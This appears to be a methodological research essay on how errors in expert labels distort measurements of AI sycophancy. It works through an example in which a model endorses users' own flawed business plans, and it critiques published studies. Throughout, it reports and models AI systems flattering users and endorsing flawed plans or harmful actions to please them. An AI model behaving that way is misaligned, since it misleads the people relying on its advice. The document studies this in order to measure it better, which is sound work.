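If the errors are independent, raters agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to the plans' true status. Each expert flags 39% of the plans, so two unrelated experts would both flag 15.2% of them. These two both flag 23.85%, and the difference, 0.0864, is the covariance of their labels. Write d for an expert's Se + Sp − 1 and g for the AI's gap, e0 − e1. The covariances are then

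cov(L₁, L₂) = π(1 − π)·d₁·d₂ and cov(L₁, E) = −π(1 − π)·d₁·g,

with a matching equation for the second expert. In the example, each expert's covariance with endorsement is −0.072. Multiplying the two covariances that involve the AI and dividing by the one that doesn't removes both experts' accuracy:

cov(L₁, E)·cov(L₂, E) / cov(L₁, L₂) = π(1 − π)·g² = 0.06.

Repeating this step with the raters' roles exchanged gives π(1 − π)·d² for each expert. The covariances therefore determine how well each rater distinguishes flawed plans from sound ones, apart from a common factor that depends on the share of plans that are flawed.

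Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the full solution for three raters and found that the share flawed depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise ones. They wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for this. One way to see it is that the three-way term measures skew. If half the plans were flawed, the two groups would lie equally far from the average and the term would be zero. When flaws are in the minority, the flawed plans lie further out. Taking

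V = −mean of (L₁ − 0.39)(L₂ − 0.39)(E − 0.60) / √(product of the three covariances),

the solution is π(1 − π) = 1/(4 + V²). In the example V is 0.408, so π(1 − π) is 0.24 and π is 40% or 60%. Taking 40%, the gap g is √(0.06/0.24), or 50 points, and

e1 = P(E = 1) − (1 − π)·g = 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

The other solution, 60%, swaps "flawed" and "sound". In it, the experts catch 15% of flawed plans and clear 25% of sound ones, and the AI endorses 80% of flawed plans. It fits the data equally well, so researchers need an outside assumption to exclude it. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, call this choosing the label orientation and note that it is enough to assume one designated rater does better than chance. That assumption seems safe for an expert looking for missing loan repayments, but less safe if "flawed" means "will fail", since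 the Nigerian judges' scores had no relation to survival.

With 1,000 plans, the standard error of this estimate is about 3.8 points. The Gart–Buck and Staquet correction had a standard error of 3.7 points with one expert whose specificity was known exactly, so adding a second expert's labels works nearly as well as knowing the first expert's specificity. But the precision depends on the experts agreeing reasonably well, because the estimate divides by their covariance. Hirota and colleagues' experts barely agreed on technical validity, and labels like theirs would make the estimate of g vary widely from sample to sample.

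A larger problem, as Pepe and Janes stress, is that data from three raters can't show whether their errors are independent. With seven unknowns, the model can usually fit the seven frequencies exactly whether or not they are.

### One expert and two pools of plans

Hui and Walter found in 1980 that two raters are enough to estimate the rate if they judge two populations and the condition is more common in one than in the other. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary paper, lists the other assumptions: each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population, and the tests' errors are independent.

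Suppose one expert and the AI both judge two pools of plans, restaurant plans, of which 40% are flawed, and software plans, of which 10% are flawed. Each pool gives three free frequencies, so there are six in total. There are also six unknowns: the expert's two error rates, the AI's two endorsement rates and the share of flawed plans in each pool.

| | Restaurant plans | Software plans |
|---|---|---|
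| Expert says "flawed" | 39% | 21% |
| AI endorses | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 16.2% | 13.05% |
| Covariance | −0.072 | −0.027 |

Let Δ be the unknown difference between the two pools' shares of flawed plans. The expert flags 18 points more of the restaurant plans than of the software plans, and the AI endorses 15 points fewer, so d·Δ = 0.18, g·Δ = 0.15, and their product is d·g·Δ² = 0.027. The restaurant covariance, ignoring its sign, is d·g·π(1 − π) = 0.072, so π(1 − π) is 2.67 times Δ² in that pool. In the software pool, π(1 − π) equals Δ². Two pairs of shares satisfy both conditions, 40% for restaurants with 10% for software, and the mirror image, 60% with 90%. The first pair gives a Δ of 30 points, a g of 0.15/0.30, or 50 points, and an e1 of 30% again.

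The method needs pools whose shares of flawed plans differ a lot. With 1,000 plans in each pool, the standard error of e1 is about 5 points here, but it would be about 13 if 30% of the software plans were flawed. Hanada and Futami prove that the two-pool solution is unique when the shares differ, but warn that the estimates can become unstable when the difference is small. They form the pools by splitting one set of items at a cutoff on a model's score. A researcher could instead split business plans by loan size. Either split requires that the error rates within each true class not vary with the score or loan size, but a missing repayment may be easier to spot when the loan is large.

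Screening applicants, as the Nigerian competition did, can produce two pools with different shares of flawed plans. But screening probably removes the most blatantly flawed plans first, so the experts and the AI would do worse on the flawed plans that remain.

Suppose the unscreened plans contain the previous section's mix of flaws: half arithmetic errors, which the experts and the AI usually spot, and half misjudged markets, which they each miss about half the time. Screening removes all the arithmetic errors and leaves a pool in which 10% of plans rest on a misjudged market. The AI's true endorsement rate on flawed plans is then 30% before screening and 50% after it. The Hui–Walter equations give 20%, which is below both true rates. Some of that error arises because the experts and the AI find the same flaws hard to spot in the unscreened pool. If their errors there were independent, the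 estimate would be 28%, which is still too low for either pool.

The data would not reveal the problem, because six unknowns again fit six frequencies. A third pool would allow a partial check, because it would add three frequencies and only one unknown.

There seems to be no published test of the method on business plans. The nearest case is in law. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes an analysis by Gastwirth and Sinclair of 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, each with a verdict from both the judge and the jury. Gastwirth and Sinclair treated the two crimes as the two pools and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges acquitted 1%. The estimated chance that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, but its standard error was 40 percentage points, so the data provide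 almost no information about that rate.

Spencer doubts that error rates are constant, since trials differ in the strength of the evidence. He also points out that a correct verdict can mean one that matches what the defendant did or one that matches what the prosecution proved. We can't tell from the model which of these it has estimated, and the same problem arises with the defect, outcome and panel meanings of "flawed".

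### Many experts who read different plans

Large studies rarely have every expert read every plan. Suppose ten experts each read 200 of the 1,000 plans, assigned at random so that two experts read each plan. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that works with such incomplete ratings. It alternates between estimating which plans are flawed and estimating how accurate each expert is, a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM).

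1. Give each plan a starting probability of being flawed, equal to the share of its raters who called it flawed. The AI counts as a rater, and its endorsement is a vote for "sound".
2. Estimate π as the average of these probabilities. Estimate an expert's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of the plans that the expert flagged and dividing by the total for all the plans that the expert read. For the false-alarm rate, do the same with the probabilities that the plans are sound. Estimate e1 and e0 for the AI in the same way, from the plans it endorsed.
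3. Recalculate each plan's probability with Bayes' rule. Multiply π by the chance that each of the plan's raters would give the verdict they gave if it were flawed. Multiply 1 − π by the corresponding chances if it were sound. The new probability is the first product divided by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An expert who didn't read a plan doesn't affect its probability. In the data from two experts and the AI, the probability for a plan that both experts flagged and the AI endorsed starts at 67%, rises to 80% after one round, and settles at 86%. The first estimate of e1 is 27% and the last is 30%.

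The probabilities used to weight the plans have to depend on the AI's answers as well as the experts' labels. A researcher who used the labels alone would repeat the earlier weighting mistake and get 44%, even if they knew both experts' error rates exactly.

EM can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, or on the mirror image, which swaps flawed and sound, so researchers should run it from several starting points. An expert's estimated error rates are also quite uncertain if that expert read few flawed plans. With 200 plans each, the experts would each see about 80 flawed ones.

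Dawid and Skene's method helps most when the raters differ in reliability. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on crowdworkers' labels of Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, keeping only the workers who agreed most and least with the trusted labels. For one model size, accuracy was 84.9% after training on majority votes and 91.6% after training on labels combined by the method. On another dataset, where trained raters were about equally reliable, the method was slightly worse than a majority vote.

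Ghiasvand and colleagues' method learns one number for each annotator, their expertise, which is the probability that they give the right label. It needs only one label per item. On simulated data with three or more categories, its estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 when the true expertise was 0.9. On questions with only two possible answers, it estimated 0.28 for an annotator with a true expertise of 0.9 when the other two annotators were poor, though it still ranked the annotators correctly. They explain that expertise is "only weakly identifiable" with two categories.

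If the only labels are "flawed" and "sound", two experts who are both wrong about a plan always agree, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the mistake. With five categories, they may well choose different wrong ones, and their disagreement would show that at least one of them is wrong.

However, the figure of 0.28 probably overstates the difficulty for a panel of business advisers. In the simulation, an annotator with an expertise of 0.1 chose the wrong answer to a two-answer question 90% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The method's scale can't represent such an annotator, but Dawid and Skene's model can, since it has separate error rates for each category.

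Hanada and Futami's results are more encouraging. They prove that labels from three or more informative raters are enough to identify every error rate if the errors are independent and the orientation is known. They also tested the approach on photographs that were each labelled by three people, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. In this test, the errors might not have been independent, and the error rates might not have been constant. When they adjusted a classifier's probabilities to match the average human label, its measured error against those labels fell from 2.8 to 0.45 points, but its error against the dataset's original labels rose. Their corrected measure showed this rise using only the human labels. However, telling an animal from a vehicle is much easier than judging a business plan, and people probably share fewer blind spots when labelling photographs.

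### When every expert misses the same flaws

In the previous section's reworked example, the AI endorsed 90 of the 100 flawed plans that the experts missed and 30 of the 300 that they caught. The example here uses the same numbers, but there are no false alarms and three experts read every plan. All three catch the same 300 flawed plans and miss the same 100.

| | Truly flawed | Truly sound | AI endorses |
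|---|---|---|---|
| All three say "flawed" (300 plans) | 300 | 0 | 30 |
| None says "flawed" (700 plans) | 100 | 600 | 570 |

The three experts never disagree. If their errors are independent, the best explanation is that all three are always right, which is what a latent-class model estimates.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share flawed (π) | 30% | 40% |
| Each expert's sensitivity | 100% | 75% |
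| AI's endorsement rate on flawed plans (e1) | 10% | 30% |
| AI's endorsement rate on sound plans (e0) | 81% | 80% |

The estimate of e1 is just the measured rate, 30/300. Its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%, and adding more plans would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A test of the model's fit would not reveal the error, even though four raters supply 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, because the model fits these data exactly. A class made up of the 300 flagged plans explains every expert's label and leaves no association unexplained.

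Adjudicating disagreements wouldn't help either, because there are none.

Shared errors also cause trouble when agreement is far from perfect. In the earlier example with two experts and the AI, there were 15% false alarms, and flaws were split between arithmetic errors and misjudged markets. The three-rater formulas then give an e1 of 18% when the truth is 30%. The Gart–Buck and Staquet correction, with the true false-alarm rate, gave 23%. The formulas also give a share flawed of 30% instead of 40% and an expert sensitivity of 88% instead of 75%. All the model's figures look reasonable, but the class it has found consists mostly of plans with blatant flaws.

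Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest considering latent-class methods when a test and its reference share errors. But a simple latent-class model doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that every pair of raters makes errors independently.

Pepe and Janes were able to check such a model against a gold standard, which is rarely possible, using data on 666 people who took three hearing tests. The gold standard showed strong dependence between the tests. Spencer compares the model's error rates with those from the gold standard.

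| | Missed cases, model | Missed cases, gold standard | False alarms, model | False alarms, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The model overestimated every test's accuracy, both for people with impaired hearing and for people without it. It also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when 42% did. The model implied a simple diagnostic rule, which was to classify someone as impaired if at least two tests were positive. Against the gold standard, that rule missed 30% of people with impaired hearing and wrongly flagged 42% of those without it.

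A survey that Spencer also discusses is an even closer parallel to the three experts. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland, in three different ways, whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and compared the answers with the university's records. According to the records, about a quarter of those who had such a grade did not report it when asked directly about a D or an F, or when asked about their worst grade. The latent-class model's estimate was 1–2%. Presumably, people who hid or had forgotten a bad grade failed to report it however the question was worded, so the model classified them as never having had one.

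Spencer explains why the errors tend to go in this direction, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax. If the raters detect the latent class better than chance, and their verdicts are related to the truth only through that class, the model's error rates can't be higher than the true ones. In an endorsement study, e1 is the AI's rate of missed flaws, so the model would make the AI look safer than it is.

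The error can go the other way if the AI is good at catching the flaws that experts miss. If it endorsed none of those 100 plans and 120 of the other 300, its true rate would still be 30%, but the model would estimate 40%.

Pepe and Janes conclude that the estimates have no merit outside the independence model. They also object that researchers estimate accuracy for a disease that nobody has defined. The model finds whatever the raters have in common, and researchers need an argument from outside the data to show that this is the disease. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is milder and calls for a careful justification of the assumptions about dependence, based partly on a clear definition of the disease and on knowledge of how the tests work. For business plans, the equivalents would be the written list of defects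 and some understanding of why advisers and language models overlook them.

### Dependence terms, priors and checked plans

One reply to this criticism is to model the shared errors. Vacek did this in 1985 by adding a covariance for each pair of tests. Later statisticians used random effects, which represent features, such as a disease's severity, that make a case easy or hard for every test.

But the model soon has more unknowns than the data can support. Three experts and the AI form six pairs, so a separate covariance for each pair among flawed plans and another among sound ones would add 12 unknowns to the original nine. That makes 21 unknowns, with only 15 free frequencies to estimate them from. Researchers therefore have to choose which kinds of dependence to allow. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) recounts that Albert and Dodd (2004),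 in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that models with different dependence structures can fit the data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. More raters would help in principle, but *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that it is typically very difficult to distinguish the main forms of dependence with ten tests or fewer.

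The three experts who always agree are an extreme case. Even if researchers know there are no false alarms, any number of the 700 unflagged plans could be flawed. If the flawed ones were the 130 that the AI declined to endorse, e1 would be 7%. If they were the 570 that it endorsed, e1 would be 69%. The data would be the same for any e1 in that range, including the model's 10%.

Another reply is to bring in outside knowledge through a Bayesian prior, as Dendukuri and Joseph proposed in 2001 for models with dependent tests. Suppose a study with planted flaws suggests that the experts catch about 75% of flaws. In the perfect-agreement example,

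e1 = Se × 10% + (1 − Se) × x,

where x is the AI's endorsement rate on the flaws that the experts missed. A sensitivity of 75% narrows e1 only to between 7.5% and 32.5%, because x could be anything. If researchers assume that the AI treats missed flaws like sound plans and endorses 80% of them, the estimate is 27.5%. If they assume it treats them like the flaws that the experts caught, the estimate stays at 10%, whatever the sensitivity.

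The labels and replies contain no information about Se or x, so the result only restates the two priors. Stating a prior is still more transparent than assuming independence, because readers can see where the answer came from. Researchers can also report how e1 changes with x.

The most effective reply is to check the true status of a few plans. Albert and Dodd studied this approach in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), for situations where a gold standard is too expensive or invasive to use on everyone. According to NIH's summary of their work, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

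In the perfect-agreement example, the useful plans to check are the 700 that nobody flagged. A random 100 of them would contain about 14 flawed plans, of which the AI would have endorsed about 13. Scaling up to all 700 gives about 100 missed flaws, 90 of them endorsed, and brings e1 to 30% with a standard error of about 4.5 points. Checking only 50 plans raises the standard error to about 6 points, but would still turn up about seven flawed plans where the model had predicted none. The researchers would also need to check some flagged plans, because in a real study they can't assume there are no false alarms.

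With these checks, the method relies on trusted labels. The checks also have to find what the experts overlooked, and a fourth adviser who reads the same text in the same way would probably also call all 700 plans sound.

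## When label errors hide sycophancy and when they exaggerate it

To test whether an AI endorses flawed plans to please their owners, researchers compare its endorsement rate with another. The second rate may come from the same AI judging a stranger's plans, from human advisers or from another model. Wrong labels distort each comparison differently. In the running example, 400 of the 1,000 plans are flawed, and experts catch 75% of the flawed plans and wrongly flag 15% of the sound ones.

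### The same plan as the user's own and as a stranger's

Suppose researchers show the AI every plan twice. In one conversation, the user says the plan is her own and she is keen to start. In the other, she says a stranger wrote it. The AI endorses 30% of the flawed plans when they are a stranger's and 50% when they are the user's own. For sound plans, the rates are 80% and 84%.

The true effect of ownership on flawed plans is therefore 20 points, which is the sycophantic part of the 50% endorsement rate. The AI would have endorsed the other 30% of flawed plans no matter whose they were.

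The experts flagged 390 plans as flawed, but 90 of them were sound. If the errors are independent, the AI endorses 162 of the 390 plans (41.5%) when they are a stranger's and about 226 (57.8%) when they are the user's own, so the measured effect of ownership is 16.3 points. The label errors make the measured rate on the user's own plans too high and the measured effect of ownership too low. Calling the whole 57.8% sycophantic would exaggerate the problem almost threefold, while reporting the 16.3 points would understate it slightly.

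The 90 sound plans cause both errors. The AI endorses most of them, which raises both measured endorsement rates. Its answer on these plans rarely depends on who wrote them, which shrinks the measured difference between the rates. Both errors grow as flawed plans become rarer.

| Share truly flawed | Measured rate, user's own plans (true rate 50%) | Measured rate, stranger's plans (true rate 30%) | Measured effect of ownership (true effect 20 points) |
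|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52.7% | 33.9% | 18.7 points |
| 40% | 57.8% | 41.5% | 16.3 points |
| 20% | 65.1% | 52.2% | 12.9 points |
| 10% | 71.9% | 62.1% | 9.7 points |

By the mixture formula, the measured effect is an average of the effects on flawed and sound plans, weighted by label precision. It is too small when ownership raises endorsement more for flawed plans, as it does here, and too large when ownership raises it more for sound ones. Suppose ownership raises another AI's endorsement of sound plans from 80% to 95%, but of flawed plans only from 30% to 35%. The true effect on flawed plans is 5 points, but the measured effect is 7.3.

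Wrong labels can't make an AI look sycophantic if ownership never changes its answer. The two endorsement rates are then equal in any group of plans, even if the experts mislabeled many of them or share the AI's blind spots. This holds only if both versions of a plan keep the same label, so the experts should judge each plan once, without knowing who the AI will be told wrote it.

Researchers can show that ownership affects the AI's endorsements without using labels. In the example, the AI endorses 600 of the 1,000 plans for a stranger and 704 for their owner. Researchers need labels only to find out how many of the extra 104 endorsements went to flawed plans (80 did).

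Asking about the same plans twice also reduces sampling error. If ownership can turn a refusal into an endorsement but never the reverse, the measured effect has a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 points if each version used a separate set of 390 flagged plans.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses a similar design for factual questions. The researchers asked a model each question with and without a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times add equally to both error rates, so the difference between the rates measures only the answers that the user's belief changed.

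That removes the AI's ordinary mistakes, like the 30% of flawed plans it endorses for anyone, but not mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a question, the user's "wrong" belief may be right. In that case, a model that moves towards the belief counts as sycophantic even though its answer has improved.

Shared blind spots can hide most of a real ownership effect. An AI may reject a plan with a blatant flaw whoever wrote it, but give the owner the benefit of the doubt when the flaw is subtle. Suppose that of the 80 extra endorsements of flawed plans, 70 go to plans whose flaws the experts missed and 10 to plans whose flaws they caught. The true effect is still 20 points, but the measured effect is 3.5 points. Applying the Gart–Buck and Staquet correction to each rate and subtracting gives −1 point, so a careful researcher would conclude that this AI isn't sycophantic.

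The opposite can happen if the AI already endorses most of the subtly flawed plans for strangers, because ownership can then raise that rate only slightly. If all 80 extra endorsements go to plans whose flaws the experts caught, the measured effect is 21.4 points and the corrected effect is 28.

### An AI and human advisers

Wrong labels can make two equally good advisers appear different, so a comparison with people lacks the protection that the ownership comparison has. Suppose the AI and a group of human advisers each endorse 30% of the flawed plans and 80% of the sound ones. The AI's errors are independent of the panel's. The human advisers come from the same trade as the panel and overlook the same flaws, so they endorse the plans that the AI endorsed in the earlier reworked example, including 90 of the 100 flawed plans that the panel missed.

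The AI's measured rate is 41.5% and the humans' is 26.2%. A paper could report that the AI endorses flawed plans 59% more often than people do, although the two are equally likely to endorse one. Correcting both rates widens the gap to 25 points.

This 15-point excess comes entirely from the covariance between the human advisers' errors and the panel's. Because the advisers have the same true rates, false alarms raise both measured rates equally and cancel out.

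The same mechanism can hide a real excess. Suppose the human advisers' errors are now independent of the panel's, perhaps because the advisers work in a different trade, and the panel used a chatbot that tends to miss the same flaws as the AI. The AI endorses 90 of the flawed plans that the panel caught and 90 of those it missed. Its true rate is therefore 45%, compared with 30% for the humans, but both have a measured rate of 41.5%.

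Using the panel as the human baseline is the extreme case. The panel never endorses a plan it has labelled "flawed", so its measured rate is zero. Its true rate is 25%, because it approved 100 of the 400 flawed plans. An AI with the panel's accuracy but independent errors would also endorse 25% of flawed plans and 85% of sound ones. Its measured rate would be 38.8%, and the whole gap between the two measured rates would come from how the researchers chose the plans.

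Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two tests against one imperfect reference, as in the simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*.

When neither test shares the reference's errors to an unusual degree, the measured difference between the tests can stay roughly correct even if label errors badly distort both rates. The same paper compares two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, in studies that used microscopy as the reference, although it misses some infections. The tests' specificities were 78.3% and 81.5% when the analysis treated microscopy as perfect, and 91.0% and 94.1% when a latent-class model allowed for its errors. The difference between the tests barely changed, from 3.2 percentage points to 3.1.

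Those simulations are another reason to report differences in points, because odds ratios were biased even when the errors were unrelated, and ratios of rates were also biased, though less. In the ownership example, the measured difference in points is about four-fifths of the true one. In relative terms, the AI truly endorses the user's own flawed plans 67% more often than a stranger's, but the measured figure is 39%.

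### One model and another

Companies and benchmark designers usually want to know which model is less sycophantic. Suppose model A endorses 30% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones, while model B endorses 34% and 60%. Model A is better on both counts. But with the experts in the example, the measured rates are 43.8% for A and 40.0% for B, so B is ranked as less sycophantic.

As in the earlier comparison of an AI with its improved version, the better model scores worse because it endorses more of the sound plans that the experts wrongly flagged. If its endorsement rate is 4 points lower on flawed plans, that lead disappears from the measured rates once its endorsement rate is more than 13 points higher on sound plans. If only 10% of all plans are flawed, the lead disappears once the difference on sound plans exceeds about 2 points.

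Labeling each plan by the majority vote of three independent experts improves the labels enough to rank the two models correctly, but only narrowly. The measured endorsement rate is then 35.8% for model A and 36.5% for model B.

For the same reason, researchers can mistake a harsher model for a less sycophantic one. Suppose a developer instructs the original AI to be critical, and it then endorses 60% of sound plans instead of 80%, but still endorses 30% of flawed ones. The measured rate falls from 41.5% to 36.9%. The developer would report progress, although the AI endorses just as many flawed plans as before and rejects 120 more sound ones.

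A similar trade-off appears in real models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing for agreement. A language model judged each transcript on two scales. The first measures whether the tested model gave in or flattered the user without good reason, and the second measures whether it responded properly to what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances.

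| Model and instruction | Sycophancy failures | Failures to acknowledge the user properly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, ordinary | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |

Grok 4.6 scores best of the eight models on sycophancy, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but far worse on the other scale. A grader who sometimes mistook kindness for agreement would therefore penalise GPT-6 Astra more than Grok. The two are only about five conversations apart on sycophancy, so a few such mistakes could decide their order. Chance could also decide it, since sycophancy rates varied by 3–5 points across repeated runs of three of the models.

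The second scale measures empathy, so it is only loosely analogous to endorsing sound plans. A model can be curt and still endorse the baker's sound plan. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote at least 54 scenarios in which the user presents good evidence and the model should change its answer. None of the eight models failed this test, even when told to put accuracy first. The drop in sycophancy therefore doesn't seem to have come from models refusing to agree with anything, at least when the evidence was explicit.

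The benchmark's construction may also have affected the ranking. For each type of scenario, the researchers wrote two candidates and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, or chose at random if it failed both or neither. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also one of the eight models in the results, with a sycophancy rate of 42.3%. If the model used for selection fails 30% of candidates, and fails the same ones each time, this rule raises its measured rate to 51%. Models with similar weaknesses would also look worse than they are, but probably by less. The effect resembles that of a panel's blind spots, because one tested model's answers help determine which scenarios are included.

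Comparing studies is also risky because each study has its own labels. The original AI's measured endorsement rate is 41.5% against a single expert and 30.6% against a unanimous panel of three with independent errors. If two papers reported these figures for two different models, a reader would see an 11-point difference even if the models behaved identically. In the second set of simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, two tests tended to be evaluated against different reference standards, and analyses that ignored this overestimated the difference between the tests.

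### Eleven models and a crowd's verdict

The most prominent comparison of AI with people is Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between March and August 2025, so the results cover an older generation of models than *FIGS* does. Their headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

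| Material | Number | Who judged the user's action | Human endorsement | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | Nobody | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts about a conflict | 2,000 | Other Reddit users | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions | 6,560 | GPT-4o | None given | 47% |

The "about 87%" is the human rate of 39% plus 48 percentage points. The 48% is the main text's figure for requests for advice, for which the paper's summary gives 49%. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The figure looks like a relative increase, but that would put the models at 58%.

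Wrong labels can't have affected this comparison, because nobody labelled the requests as sensible or foolish. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't show whether the humans or the models were right. Suppose both rates cover the same requests. If the human verdicts were all correct, 61% of the actions were flawed and the models endorsed at least 79% of those. If the models' verdicts were all correct, only 13% were flawed and the humans rejected at least 55% of the sound actions. The true share of flawed actions is presumably somewhere between 13% and 61%, but the two rates alone can't determine it.

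The rates don't quite cover the same requests either. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, because human annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. The typical model took an explicit position on 885 of the 3,027 requests. When the researchers included the other replies, using several methods, models still endorsed actions much more often than humans did.

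The Reddit posts are closer to the problem of labelling plans. On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote on the answers. Cheng and colleagues used the top comment's verdict as a proxy for the truth and kept 2,000 posts where the verdict was that the poster was at fault. They told each model to reply only with one of the forum's two verdicts, at fault or not at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

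The human rate had to be 0% because the researchers selected posts that the crowd had condemned, so it is not a separate finding. The panel's rate is likewise zero when the panel is judged by its own labels. A new group of people reading the same posts would almost certainly clear some of the posters.

### How much label error could explain

The 51% comes from the models' answers, so it isn't zero by construction, but some of it could reflect posters whom the crowd wrongly condemned. If the models cleared every poster who was really in the right and nobody else, 51% of the labels would have to be wrong. If they cleared only 90% of the posters who were in the right, and still nobody else, 57% of the labels would have to be wrong. Label error alone can therefore explain the result only if more than half of the crowd's verdicts on these posts were wrong.

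Even a smaller share of wrong labels would change how bad the models look. The table gives the share of posters truly in the wrong whom the models cleared, under two assumptions about how the models treat the other posters.

| Share of labels that are wrong | If models clear everyone who was in the right | If they clear 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 51% |
| 10% | 46% | 47% |
| 20% | 39% | 41% |
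| 30% | 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 18% | 25% |
| 50% | 2% | 12% |

The first of these columns gives the lowest rate compatible with the data for these posts, even if the models and the crowd share errors.

Most of the forum's "at fault" verdicts could be wrong even if its voters were as accurate as the example's experts. This would happen if fewer than 16% of posters were really at fault. The true share depends partly on what counts as bad behaviour. Under the panel meaning of being in the wrong, the 51% is the rate at which the models disagree with the forum. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population.

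The models' verdicts on posters the crowd cleared would help to interpret the 51%. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would clear 50% of the posters the crowd blamed, without being sycophantic. If the models also cleared about half of the posters the crowd supported, they would be poor judges of such conflicts. If they cleared nearly all of those posters, they would be distinguishing between the two groups but would be more lenient than the crowd. Including these verdicts would also provide the overall endorsement rate that the Gart–Buck and Staquet correction needs.

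Label error is a weaker explanation for the models' endorsement of harmful actions. GPT-4o selected these statements, and two research assistants checked 388 of them. One assistant rated 85% as describing actions that would be harmful to affirm, and the other rated 97% that way. Even if 15% of the statements were harmless and the models endorsed all of them, the models would still have had to endorse 38% of the harmful ones to average 47%.

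That figure assumes that harmless statements are no more common among those that the models explicitly endorsed or rejected than in the full set. The typical model gave such a clear verdict on 1,432 statements, and harmless ones may have been more likely to draw a clear endorsement. The study also tested GPT-4o, which had chosen the statements and later graded the replies. A model seems less likely to endorse an action that it has classified as problematic, so the comparison with the other ten models may favour GPT-4o.

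In two of the study's experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues used four Reddit posts that the crowd had condemned and GPT-4o had cleared. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves as more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

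Choosing cases where the crowd and the AI disagree makes wrong labels more likely. In the business-plan example, 77% of all "flawed" labels are right, but only 56% are right among plans the AI endorsed. The replies changed what participants thought, whether the crowd or the AI was right about the posts. But the claim that supportive replies distorted participants' judgement depends on whether the crowd was right about these four conflicts.

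### Which people to compare with

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, questioned the human baselines in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng's main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments and expert replies may not capture how people talk to each other in real life. Meng adds that "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically".

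Cheng and colleagues agree in their response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI in several roles, such as adviser, editor and neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as an objective outsider. They say the findings held when they used the judgements of online crowdworkers instead. They write that it is an open question whether friends and relatives would differ more or less from AI.

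The result can depend on which people the AI is compared with. Suppose the AI endorses 50% of flawed plans when they are the user's own. The baker's friends also endorse 50%, but advisers who don't know her endorse 30%. The AI's excess is then 20 points over the advisers and zero over the friends. Both comparisons are accurate. The first shows how far the AI falls short of disinterested advice, and the second shows whether the baker would have done better to ask a friend.

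Using crowdworkers deals with a separate problem, that the forum's own rate had to be zero. The crowdworkers didn't vote on the posts, so their rate is a real measurement. But they may share the forum users' assumptions about how people should behave. If so, they will tend to repeat the forum's mistakes, as the human advisers repeated the panel's, and the models' rate will exceed theirs by too much.

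Researchers don't need a group of people to find out whether the models favour the person asking. They could give each model the same 2,000 posts again, rewritten as if by a bystander, and compare the two sets of verdicts. The forum's mistakes might make the difference look smaller or larger than it is for posters who were really in the wrong, but they couldn't create a difference if the models judged both versions alike.
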